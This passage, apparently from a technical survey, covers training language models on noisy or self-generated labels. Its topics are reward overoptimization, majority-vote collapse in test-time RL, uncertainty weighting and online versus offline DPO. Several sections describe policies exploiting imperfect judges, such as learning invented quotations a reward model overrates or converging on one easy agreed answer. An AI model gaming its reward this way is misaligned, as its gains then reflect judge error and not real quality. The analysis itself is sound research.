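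When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as the stored answers, the model ended up 6.7% to 27.8% below where it had started. This is puzzling because most such labels should be inactive, and inactive noise was fairly mild in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where the model improved from 24.8 to 36.2 even with 90% noise. Part of the reason may be that 80 of the 800 labels in Yang and colleagues' experiment were still correct. Another may be that a random number sometimes matches a sample. If one solution in a group of 16 earns the reward, its advantage is 3.9, so GRPO reinforces these rare accidental matches most strongly. A string that the model is unlikely to write almost never causes such a match. Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate five times as high, which would make each accidental match more harmful.

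### Errors that nobody planted

Real errors may have a different pattern from planted ones. Zhu and Kang corrected the 372 faulty examples in their sample of 600 from BIRD, then trained five large models on both the original and corrected versions. On a separate set of questions with corrected answers, training on the original version gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy. This is a realistic case of persistent noise because people made the mistakes while writing the dataset, but it is also a severe one because 62% of the examples contained a mistake.

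*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) deals with another natural source of errors, the mistakes a language model makes when sorting texts into two classes. The model first divides unlabelled examples into a "positive" and a "negative" group. Both groups contain mistakes, but the "positive" group has a higher share of true positives. The method trains a classifier on the difference between the groups, uses it to sort the examples again, and repeats the process.

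Suppose 80% of the first group and 30% of the second are truly positive. One can estimate the average of any quantity over the true positives, such as the classifier's loss, by taking 1.4 times its average in the first group and subtracting 0.4 times its average in the second. The true positives then have a total weight of $1.4 \times 0.8 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 1$, and the true negatives have $1.4 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0$, so the mistakes cancel without anyone having to find them individually. The method needs only an estimate of the two percentages, which a small hand-labelled sample can provide.

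Asano and colleagues tested this method on patents, protein structures and texts in less common languages. It improved on the language model's first labels and on attempts by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to correct their own labels. But the calculation assumes that the true positives in both groups are alike. A language model is more likely to misplace the difficult ones, so the positives in the second group will tend to be harder than those in the first, and the cancellation will only be approximate.

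## How accurate quality estimates are over repeated rounds

Online Label Refinement works only while the policy's majority answers are mostly right. Similarly, every method that revises targets needs its quality estimate to stay accurate for as long as training relies on it. The estimate may come from a reward model, a language model or a vote among samples. A check before training cannot establish that it will stay accurate, because training changes the responses being assessed and favours those whose quality is overestimated.

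### Selection picks out the judge's mistakes

A reward model predicts human preference from features that correlated with it in the training data. It cannot check whether a response is true, so a confident tone or a well-organised list can raise the score of a wrong answer.

Suppose the true quality of a policy's explanations of why the sky is blue averages 6, with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero over all responses. But if a method samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, it may have kept that response because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

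| Responses sampled | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 6.80 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 7.46 | 6.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 8.50 | 7.25 | 1.25 |

The true quality rises, so selection still helps, but half of the apparent improvement is error. With normally distributed quality and errors, the share is

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

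where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of true quality and $\sigma_e$ that of the judge's errors. If the policy's responses become more alike and $\sigma_q$ falls to 0.5, error makes up 80% of the apparent improvement, although the judge is no worse than before.

This problem affects both responses in a preference pair. If the chosen response is the highest-scoring of four and the rejected response is the lowest-scoring, the average score gap in the first example is 2.91, while the average gap in true quality is 1.46. Keeping only the pairs with the widest score gaps selects for error a second time.

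Errors that favour one kind of response do more damage. Suppose 1% of the explanations contain an invented quotation from a physicist, and the reward model scores all of these above every honest explanation. With 16 samples per prompt, 15% of the winners contain an invented quotation. If the policy learned to write exactly like the winners, 92% of the next round's winners would contain one. Yet a test on the original policy's responses would barely reveal the flaw, because only 1% of them have it.

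### As the policy moves away from the judge's training data

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how overoptimization usually proceeds. As a policy trains against a fixed reward model, its score from that model almost always rises, but its quality as judged by true preference improves for a while and then often declines. To study this, researchers use a gold reward model, as in the filtered DPO experiments, to label training data for a smaller reward model. They then train the policy against the smaller model and use the gold model to detect when the two scores diverge. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem.

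A fixed judge can become less accurate as the policy it scores changes. For example, a reward model might pick the better response 90% of the time when only one of the two cites a source, and 55% of the time otherwise. If 20% of the policy's responses cite a source, 32% of pairs differ in this way, and the reward model's accuracy is about 66%. If training raises the share of responses that cite a source to 95%, fewer than 10% of pairs differ in this way, and accuracy falls to about 58%.

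Comparisons also get harder as the responses become closer in quality. With the error from the first example, the judge picks the better response 92% of the time when the two differ by 2 points of true quality, 76% when they differ by 1, and 64% when they differ by half a point.

Retraining the judge on the new policy's responses can recover some of the lost accuracy. In each round of iterated RLHF, developers collect new preference labels, update the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf and colleagues simulated this with a gold reward model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Overoptimization decreased as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained.

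Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust option, though it left less room for optimisation. It was probably robust because it discards any ways the policy learned to exploit an earlier reward model. Iterative Label Refinement restarts from the pretrained model for much the same reason.

In such a simulation, the gold model defines what is correct, so the new labels are correct by definition. People and language models make mistakes, and retraining on their labels would teach the new judge some of those mistakes. The results of Wolf and colleagues are therefore probably closer to the best case than to the typical one.

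### Language models as judges

A language model can judge responses directly when prompted for a score or a comparison. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had the policy write several responses to each prompt and score them, then trained it with DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses. Because the judge and the policy are the same model, the judge changes in every round without new human labels. Results were still improving when the researchers stopped after three iterations, so their experiment does not show where the gains end.

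There are two reasons to expect them to end. First, a model may give high marks to its own false beliefs, a weakness Middo shares. Second, as the policy improves, even its worst responses become fairly good, so the true quality gap within a pair shrinks and the judge's errors determine more of the labels.

A separate judge need not be large. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained OPT-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, on part of Anthropic's HH data with its human labels. They hid the labels on the rest and had the small model choose between the two responses, using DPO's implicit reward as the score. Larger models then trained on either the small model's choices or the original human ones. A gold reward model scored the results:

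| Model trained | Labels from OPT-125M | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |

The size of the judge made little difference. With OPT-1.3B as the policy, labels from a 1.3B judge led to a score of 4.78, and labels from Llama-3-8B led to 4.91. Labels from GPT-4, which was only prompted and not trained on the human labels, led to 4.52.

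When the small judge disagreed with the human label, the judge's choice was better in nearly half of the cases, so the two were about equally reliable on those pairs. This is consistent with a separate comparison in which GPT-4 preferred the small judge's policies about 50% of the time. The small judge's simplicity may even help, because a model that learns general patterns from many annotators will not reproduce each annotator's random mistakes. Like GPT-4, the small judge was least reliable when the two responses were of similar quality.

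Tao and Li labelled a fixed set of pairs similar to those the judge had learned from. Their results therefore support using a cheap judge for one round, but don't show that it stays accurate after the policy changes.

### Majority answers

Yang, Zhu and colleagues compared Online Label Refinement with test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which uses majority answers as its only labels. TTRL trains the model on the same problems it has to solve, without using their correct answers.

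Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong majority answer. The sample may be unlucky, so that the vote differs from the answer the policy gives most often in the long run. Or the policy's most common answer may itself be wrong. They analyse problems with two possible answers. If the policy gives the correct one with probability $\rho$, the chance that a vote among $m$ samples differs from the long-run majority is at most

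$$\exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

The bound shrinks quickly as $m$ grows, so more samples solve the first problem but make the second one worse. The table gives the exact chance that the majority answer is correct.

| Samples | Policy is right 60% of the time | Policy is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 33 | 88% | 12% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

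Real problems have many possible answers, so the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. But if the policy's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select it. The share of samples that agree doesn't help tell whether the winning answer is correct.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested TTRL with five small models on six benchmarks. They reported the final checkpoint of each run, on the grounds that nobody would know in advance when to stop. TTRL improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 cases, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. Some of the results, with accuracy before and after training in per cent:

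| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7 → 62.3 | 0.8 → collapse | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 → 70.9 | 2.4 → 3.3 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0 → 79.5 | 6.1 → 17.4 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 → 57.4 | 0.3 → collapse | 43.5 → collapse |

The collapses on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, happened where the model could solve almost nothing at the start. Starting accuracy does not fully explain the results, though. Llama began MATH500 at 40.3% and improved by 17 points, while Qwen2.5-1.5B began the ten-option MMLU-Pro questions at 39.5% and fell to about chance level. A policy can average 40% by being right 40% of the time on every problem or by always being right on 40% of them, and its vote is reliable on the problems it can solve only in the second case.

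When the 1.5B model collapsed on AIME 2025, its majority answers were almost all wrong from the start. Accuracy fell to zero, yet the average share of samples that agreed with the majority answer rose steadily towards 100%, which on its own would have looked like growing confidence.

Judging by their scores, the successful runs also ended in near-total agreement. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and each score averages 32 attempts per problem, so most values between 0 and 100 are possible. Yet many of the final scores on the AIME tests are 3.3, 13.3, 16.7 or 20.0, which correspond to exactly 1, 4, 5 and 6 solved problems. Such scores would be expected if the policy gave the same answer every time it attempted a problem. At that point the vote provides no further training signal, whether the answer is right or wrong.

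The same decline happens on larger training sets. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority answers as labels. Performance on separate benchmarks improved at first and then dropped sharply. The majority answers had been getting steadily less accurate before the drop.

They then repeated the training but used the true answers to leave out every problem whose majority answer was wrong. This stabilised training, which is good evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse. If repeated training on the model's own answers had caused it, removing the wrong ones would have made less difference.

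*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) had reported the same early improvement followed by collapse. A recent survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), attributes this result to the policy learning to exploit its own labels. For instance, a policy that gave the same easy answer to every problem would earn the full reward, because all its samples would agree.

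### Making the vote more stable

Wang, Wang and colleagues do not try to correct a wrong long-run majority, which they consider generally impossible to detect without outside information. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, deals with unlucky samples. It builds preference pairs from solutions that do and do not match the selected answer, then weights each pair within a problem by

$$\nu^{1/(2\kappa)}$$

where $\kappa$ is the share of samples with the majority answer and $\nu$ is the policy's current preference for the chosen solution, calculated from DPO's implicit rewards. Take two pairs with $\nu$ of 0.8 and 0.4. If all but a few samples agree, the weights are about 59% and 41%. If only a quarter agree, they are 80% and 20%. A weak majority therefore shifts the weight towards pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled, and these produce smaller updates.

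This can have little effect at first, because the policy is its own reference model at the start of each step, so $\nu$ is one half for every pair and all the weights are equal. The weights begin to differ only after the first update within the step. Replacing the variable exponent with a constant one lowered the 3B Qwen model's accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH500. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of these drops is due to chance.

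The method also stores the solutions to a problem the first time all samples agree on an answer. If a later vote disagrees with the stored answer, the policy trains on the stored solutions instead. This raised the Llama model's score on MATH500 from 56.3% to 58.4%. If the first unanimous answer was wrong, however, the policy trains on the wrong solutions even when a later vote is correct.

PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 cases. Two of those 24 were AIME runs in which all four methods collapsed. Its clearest success was on MMLU-Pro, where the 1.5B model reached 45.3% instead of falling to 10.9%.

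Other safeguards check for signs that the vote is going wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, and Co-Rewarding, which compares answers across related questions and uses a slowly updated teacher. According to the survey, such rewards still depend on the model's own answers.

### Confidence and uncertainty

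The simplest way to use a policy's confidence in training is to reward it. RENT, one of the methods in the TTRL comparison, rewards the policy for lower entropy in its predictions, which indicates higher confidence. It collapsed in 11 of the 30 cases, compared with three for TTRL. A policy can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and a direct reward for confidence encourages this.

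A more cautious use is to reduce the influence of doubtful labels. This matters for DPO because, as Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, it makes its largest updates on pairs where the policy still disagrees with the label. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the policy has learned to rank nearly all pairs correctly, with a difference of 2 between the implicit rewards. DPO then gives each correctly labelled pair a weight of 0.12 and each wrongly labelled pair a weight of 0.88, so the wrong 10% supply about 45% of the total weight.

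Houliston and colleagues estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models. When the models disagree about a response, its uncertainty $u$ is high. The simpler of their two main methods adds $u(y_c)-u(y_r)$ to the difference in implicit rewards inside DPO's $\sigma$. If the chosen response has an uncertainty of 2 and the rejected one has none, the pair's initial weight drops from 0.5 to 0.12. If both have an uncertainty of 2, the two terms cancel and the weight stays at 0.5, even though this pair is more uncertain.

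Their preferred method avoids the cancellation by multiplying each implicit reward by $e^{u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls the strength of the effect. But the implicit rewards are zero before the first update, so at that point the factor enlarges the gradient without reducing the weight. The first step on an uncertain pair is therefore larger than in ordinary DPO, and damping begins only once the policy has started to separate the pair. The method did better than DPO overall on the HH data with GPT-2 Medium, a very small model by current standards.

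#### Uncertainty-based selection: UPO

Uncertainty-enhanced Preference Optimization (UPO) applies the idea over several rounds. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, have the policy write at least four responses per prompt and rank them with a reward model. A second model, the estimator, then predicts whether each resulting pair is in the right order. It does this ten times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. UPO measures uncertainty as

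$$B = H\!\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} p_t\right) - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} H(p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability that the order is right in pass $t$, and $H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy, which is highest at one half. Pairs with a low $B$ are more likely to enter the training set.

$B$ measures how much the passes disagree with each other, not whether they support the label. If five passes give 0.9 and five give 0.1, $B$ is about 0.37, and the pair is less likely to be selected. If all ten give the same value, $B$ is zero, whether that value is 0.9, 0.5 or even 0.1, which means that the estimator consistently scores the order as wrong.

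UPO also changes the loss, giving the original order of each pair weight $1-\alpha$ and the reverse order weight $\alpha$. The printed formula is $\alpha = 1/(P+1)$, where $P$ is the pair's probability of selection. Since $P$ is at most 1, the reverse order always gets at least half the weight. With 1,000 equally certain pairs, each $P$ is 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 0.999, so the policy would learn almost every preference backwards. The trained models improved, so the code must differ from the printed formula.

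To measure selection errors, Wang, Zhou and colleagues built three test sets of 200 pairs each. UPO's selection had an error rate more than 20% lower than random selection and more than 10% lower than pairing the top-scoring response with a random worse one. Its error rate was only a little over 3% lower than choosing the pair with the widest score gap, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 pairs.

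On AlpacaEval 2, a 7B Zephyr model won 5.8% of comparisons against GPT-4's responses after SFT, 9.1% after DPO and 13.0% after UPO. Repeated DPO on the generated pairs without the estimator gave 10.8%, and UPO without its adjustment to the loss gave 12.7%. Most of UPO's gain over repeated DPO therefore came from selecting the pairs.

The gains stopped early. These are the results by round, with the Zephyr model compared to its own SFT version and a 7B Qwen model tested on mathematics:

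| Stage | Win rate against SFT | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.4% | 88.3% | 55.0% |
| UPO, round 1 | 69.9% | 88.5% | 55.4% |
| UPO, round 2 | 71.5% | 88.6% | 55.7% |
| UPO, round 3 | 70.2% | 88.4% | 55.6% |

Every column peaks in the second round. The changes on mathematics are too small to mean much, but the win rates suggest that selection delayed the plateau only briefly, if at all. Pooling the selected pairs from all three rounds and training once with DPO gave a win rate of 70.4%, about the same as the third round. Against GPT-4's responses, the pooled version did slightly worse than UPO, at 12.0%.

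#### Confidence weighting: CW-PO

Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO) has a small language model label preference pairs and weights each pair according to that model's confidence. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, the pairs the small model labeled most confidently made better training data than the full set of human labels. CW-PO with 20% of the human annotations outperformed standard DPO with all of them.

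This agrees with Tao and Li's finding that a small judge is most reliable when one response is clearly better. It does not show that the discarded human labels were mostly wrong, because the pairs the small model labels with high confidence also tend to have larger differences in quality. Geng and colleagues found that models learn more from such pairs even when all the labels are right. A fair test of the confidence estimate would compare the small model's high-confidence pairs with human-labelled pairs that have equally large differences in quality.

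A confidence estimate needs to be based on information that doesn't contain the error it is meant to catch. The ensemble, the dropout passes and the small judge all depend on preference data, which may contain that error. If every annotator liked invented quotations, all three methods would give high confidence to high ratings for responses that include them.

### A few clean labels for the reward model

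*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how unreliable the other labels are. Each label marks a single response as good or bad. For each response, *CleanRM* estimates two error rates: $\mu$, the chance that a good response like this one is labelled "bad", and $\nu$, the chance that a bad one is labelled "good". The rates vary between responses because one that ignores an explicit instruction is easier to judge than one that offers sympathy instead of practical help.

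To find the rates, CleanRM adjusts the noisy labels until the combined distribution of responses and labels resembles that of the clean set. It compares the two with optimal transport, which calculates the least costly way to turn one distribution into the other. The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. For a response with the label "good", it is

$$\tilde\ell_{\text{good}} = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_{\text{good}} - \mu\,\ell_{\text{bad}}}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

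where $\ell_{\text{good}}$ and $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ are the ordinary losses for the two labels. The formula for "bad" swaps the two losses and the two rates. If $\mu$ is 0.2 and $\nu$ is 0.1, a truly good response contributes the first formula 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The terms with $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ cancel, and the average is exactly $\ell_{\text{good}}$. This works only if the estimated rates are right.

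Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest at rates that varied by response. The table shows $R^2$ on clean test data, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No correction | Best of 20 other methods | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
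| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error, but several other methods had a lower mean absolute error. Using one error rate for all responses cut CleanRM's $R^2$ on HelpSteer from 0.34 to 0.10. The comparison does not include a reward model trained on the clean 5% alone, so it does not show how much the noisy labels contribute.

The better reward models led to safer policies. Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, was 0.67 after GRPO training with the uncorrected reward model, 0.75 with the best alternative and 0.79 with CleanRM. An 8B Llama model scored 0.52, 0.67 and 0.70, in the same order.

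These experiments correct a reward model once, on a fixed dataset. The estimated error rates apply to responses like those in the clean set, but a policy that trains for several rounds will eventually produce different ones. Keeping the correction accurate would probably require a small clean sample from each new policy. This is far less work than relabelling everything, but people would have to keep labelling data after the first round.

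### Buying true labels for selected problems

Wang, Lu and colleagues' method chooses which problems to label during training, a setting they call Reinforcement Learning with Active Verifiable Rewards (RLAVR). In each batch, the system can request the correct answers to a limited share of the problems, 20% in the main experiments.

They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the GRPO advantages $A$. If $\tilde A$ are the advantages under the majority answer, the Corrective Advantage Gap is the length of the difference, $\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert$. Take eight solutions to 17 × 6:

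- If the majority answer is 102, the true label changes nothing and the gap is 0.
- If five solutions end in 92, two in 102 and one in 97, the gap is about 5.3. The majority answer punishes the two correct solutions, and the true label would reward them.
- If five end in 92 and none in 102, the gap is about 2.8. The true label would stop the policy from learning 92, but it could not reward a correct solution because there isn't one.

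In the second case, the update under the wrong label points mostly away from the update under the correct label. If the eight solutions had equally large and unrelated gradients, the cosine between the two updates would be −0.75, where −1 means exactly opposite directions.

CARE has to predict the gap before buying labels, because calculating it requires the correct answer. The method uses two small classifiers that learn from the labels bought so far. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, based on the model's internal representations, the lengths of the solutions and the distribution of answers. CARE keeps the majority answers rated most likely to be right, which covered 10% to 25% of the problems in the mathematics experiments. The second classifier predicts the gap for the remaining problems, and CARE buys labels where the predicted gap is largest. It drops the other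 problems, which make up more than half of each batch.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true labels at random, majority answers for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE with 20% true labels | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
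| All true labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closes between 55% and 88% of the gap between majority answers and true labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues define their goal as the best checkpoint of a run, so the figures for majority answers probably come from before the collapse. Someone who did not know when to stop training would see a larger difference.

Random purchases hardly helped. Even ideal selection, which used the true gaps to choose which labels to buy, reached only 39.5% with the 8B model, because it kept the majority answers for all the other problems. Every selection method improved when the researchers trained only on the purchased labels. Much of CARE's advantage therefore comes from discarding doubtful labels. On a set of logic puzzles, the 1.7B version of CARE kept no majority answers. With true labels for a fifth of the problems, it scored 21.0%, compared with 20.9% with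 true labels for every problem and 3.6% with majority answers.

Buying correct labels for a random fifth of the problems did not prevent a collapse. Training still rewarded correct solutions to those problems, but it also rewarded wrong majority answers among the other four fifths. In this experiment, keeping human data prevented the decline only when the method also removed most of the generated labels it could not rely on.

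Responses in the original SFT dataset can go out of date once the policy produces better ones, even if people wrote them. Labels that record whether an answer is correct stay valid, so they remain useful for checking the judge long after that point.

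## Matched comparisons of static, periodically refreshed and online data

A developer can keep training responses from going out of date by having the policy generate new ones throughout training. But generating responses takes time and computing power, and a person or a model has to judge them. Measuring the benefit of new responses requires comparisons in which little else changes.

Both runs in a fair comparison start from the same model and use the same prompts and the same judge. Otherwise a better judge could produce an improvement that looks like the effect of fresh data. Ideally, the runs would also use equal numbers of labels and training steps and equal total compute, but these goals conflict. Suppose each update uses 64 prompts and a static dataset has 6,400 pairs. After 1,000 updates, static training has used every pair ten times, while online training, which labels a new pair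 for every prompt, has used 64,000 labels. With a limit of 6,400 labels, online training would have to stop after 100 updates. Researchers therefore have to choose what to hold equal, and the result can depend on that choice.

### Online and semi-online DPO

Online DPO generates its training data one batch at a time. For each update:

1. The current policy writes several responses to every prompt in the batch.
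2. A judge scores the responses.
3. A high-scoring and a low-scoring response to each prompt become a preference pair.
4. The policy makes one DPO update on these pairs.

In semi-online DPO, a separate copy of the policy, the generator, writes the responses, so the data need not be on-policy at every update. Training changes the policy but not the generator, which receives the policy's latest parameters every $s$ updates. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses $s$ to describe the range from online to offline training. Training is fully online, with on-policy data at every update, when $s = 1$. With $s = \infty$, the generator remains the starting model, so training is offline DPO on that model's own responses.

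If the generator is synchronised with the policy every $s$ updates, it lags by 0 to $s-1$ updates, or $(s-1)/2$ on average. The average lag is 4.5 updates for $s = 10$, 49.5 for $s = 100$, and 499.5 for an offline run of 1,000 updates.

### The same data in a different order

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to changing only the freshness of the data. The experiment used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses. An 11B "golden" preference model stood in for human judgement and labelled four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons between chatbots. The offline policy, with 770M parameters, trained directly on those labels. A smaller preference model, trained on the same labels, judged the online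 policy's new responses.

Two features of the design favoured the offline policy. Its labels came directly from the golden model, while the online policy's judge made mistakes, and more of them as the policy moved away from the original data. The researchers also tried many learning rates and other settings for offline training but only one configuration for online training. Even so, the online policy reached a higher peak on all four datasets. It was also generally better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the budget the researchers held equal. They did not equalise compute, and online training used more.

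They then saved all 128,000 pairs from the online run and trained a new copy of the starting policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order gave essentially the same result as the online run, because every update was the same. Training on them in a random order did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the datasets, but came close to the online result on the chatbot comparisons.

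Both orders used the same responses and labels, so neither the quality nor the variety of the data can explain the difference. The orders differed in when the policy was trained on each pair. A pair from late in the online run compares two responses that the policy was likely to generate at that point. If shuffling moves that pair to the start of training, the policy might almost never generate either response, so learning to rank them would do little to improve the responses it does generate.

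Shuffling the data hurt performance only when it changed the order a lot, so the data doesn't have to be exactly on-policy.

The order also mattered less with a loss that trained the policy to imitate the better response in each pair. Shuffled data then worked about as well as online data, probably because imitation always makes the better response more probable, while a ranking loss can fall even when both responses become less probable, as long as the worse one's probability drops more. In the IPO experiments, the better responses in the original dataset did become less probable, most of all in offline training.

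### From static to online in small steps

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the schedules between static and online data on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model that had already been post-trained. They used mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and ordinary user requests with responses scored by a reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three mathematics tests.

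| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half the improvement of online DPO. Refreshing the data every 100 updates achieved essentially the full improvement, which agrees with the finding that slight shuffling does no harm. The reported errors, about 1.5 points on Math500 and 5 on AMC23, measure variation across sampled answers, not across training runs. They are too large for us to rank the semi-online and online methods.

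The gap between offline and online DPO on mathematics is due partly to the reference model, as well as to data freshness. The semi-online and online runs updated the reference model along with the generator, while the offline run kept the starting model as its reference. Updating the reference lets the policy move further from the starting model, because DPO then measures changes against a more recent version. With a fixed reference, online DPO on mathematics became unstable, and its responses became extremely short and its performance got worse.

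The experiment on user requests doesn't have this problem, because the reference model stayed fixed in every method. The table shows scores on two benchmarks, each with two versions of GPT-4 as judge. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates adjusted for response length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
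| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On this task, online DPO beats offline DPO by 12 to 30 points. Semi-online training is close to online training in most columns, but at $s = 10$ it is seven points behind on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o is the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues found a refresh interval of $s = 100$ too unstable for this task, so an interval that works on one task may fail on another.

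Part of online DPO's lead may come from having more data rather than fresher data. The researchers used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so training went through the prompts 48 times. If offline DPO reused its stored pairs, as it normally does, it learned from 1,000 pairs while online DPO learned from 48,000. Drawing new responses from the starting model on every pass would separate the two effects, because offline DPO would then have as many pairs as online DPO, but none from the updated model.

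The gains are also specific to what the judge rewards. Online DPO on user requests alone lowered Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks at once avoided this drop, scoring 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as judge. There was no matching offline run, so it is unclear whether static data would have caused a similar drop.

Online training on mathematics also made the policy's predictions much less varied. This could eventually limit the value of fresh data, because a prompt gives a usable pair only if some responses are right and others wrong. When Lanchantin and colleagues combined the two tasks, roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch gave no usable pair.

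### When the model's own responses are a poor start

Both studies began with policies whose own responses were a reasonable source of training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tried weaker starting models as well. They compared responses from the policy with responses from other models in UltraFeedback, and had one preference model, PairRM, label both kinds. Each policy trained for two rounds, with every combination of static and fresh data. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

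| Data in each round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Fresh | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Fresh, then static | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama did better with fresh data in every case. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, did much better with static data in the first round. After that round, fresh data helped it far more than further static data, and static data followed by fresh data gave its best score by almost ten points. Phi-2 seemed to do slightly better with static data throughout, but its scores were so low and so close together that chance could explain much of the pattern.

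Sun and colleagues divide alignment into a "preference injection" stage, when a model needs varied responses, and a "preference fine-tuning" stage, when it needs good ones. They propose determining which stage a model is in by estimating whether the static responses or the model's own are closer to what the judge prefers.

Another, simpler explanation for Zephyr's results is that UltraFeedback's responses may have been better than Zephyr's own at the start but no better after one round. Zephyr's average response more than doubled in length in that round, so the model probably learned from the static data to write fuller answers than it would have sampled itself. If so, static data is useful until the policy's own responses are as good.

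The static responses came from other models and the fresh ones from the policy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a response's age from the effect of which model wrote it. A second round on the policy's old responses would have shown how much new sampling contributes. For Llama, such a run would fall between the two arms that differ by eight points after a fresh first round.

### The case for static data

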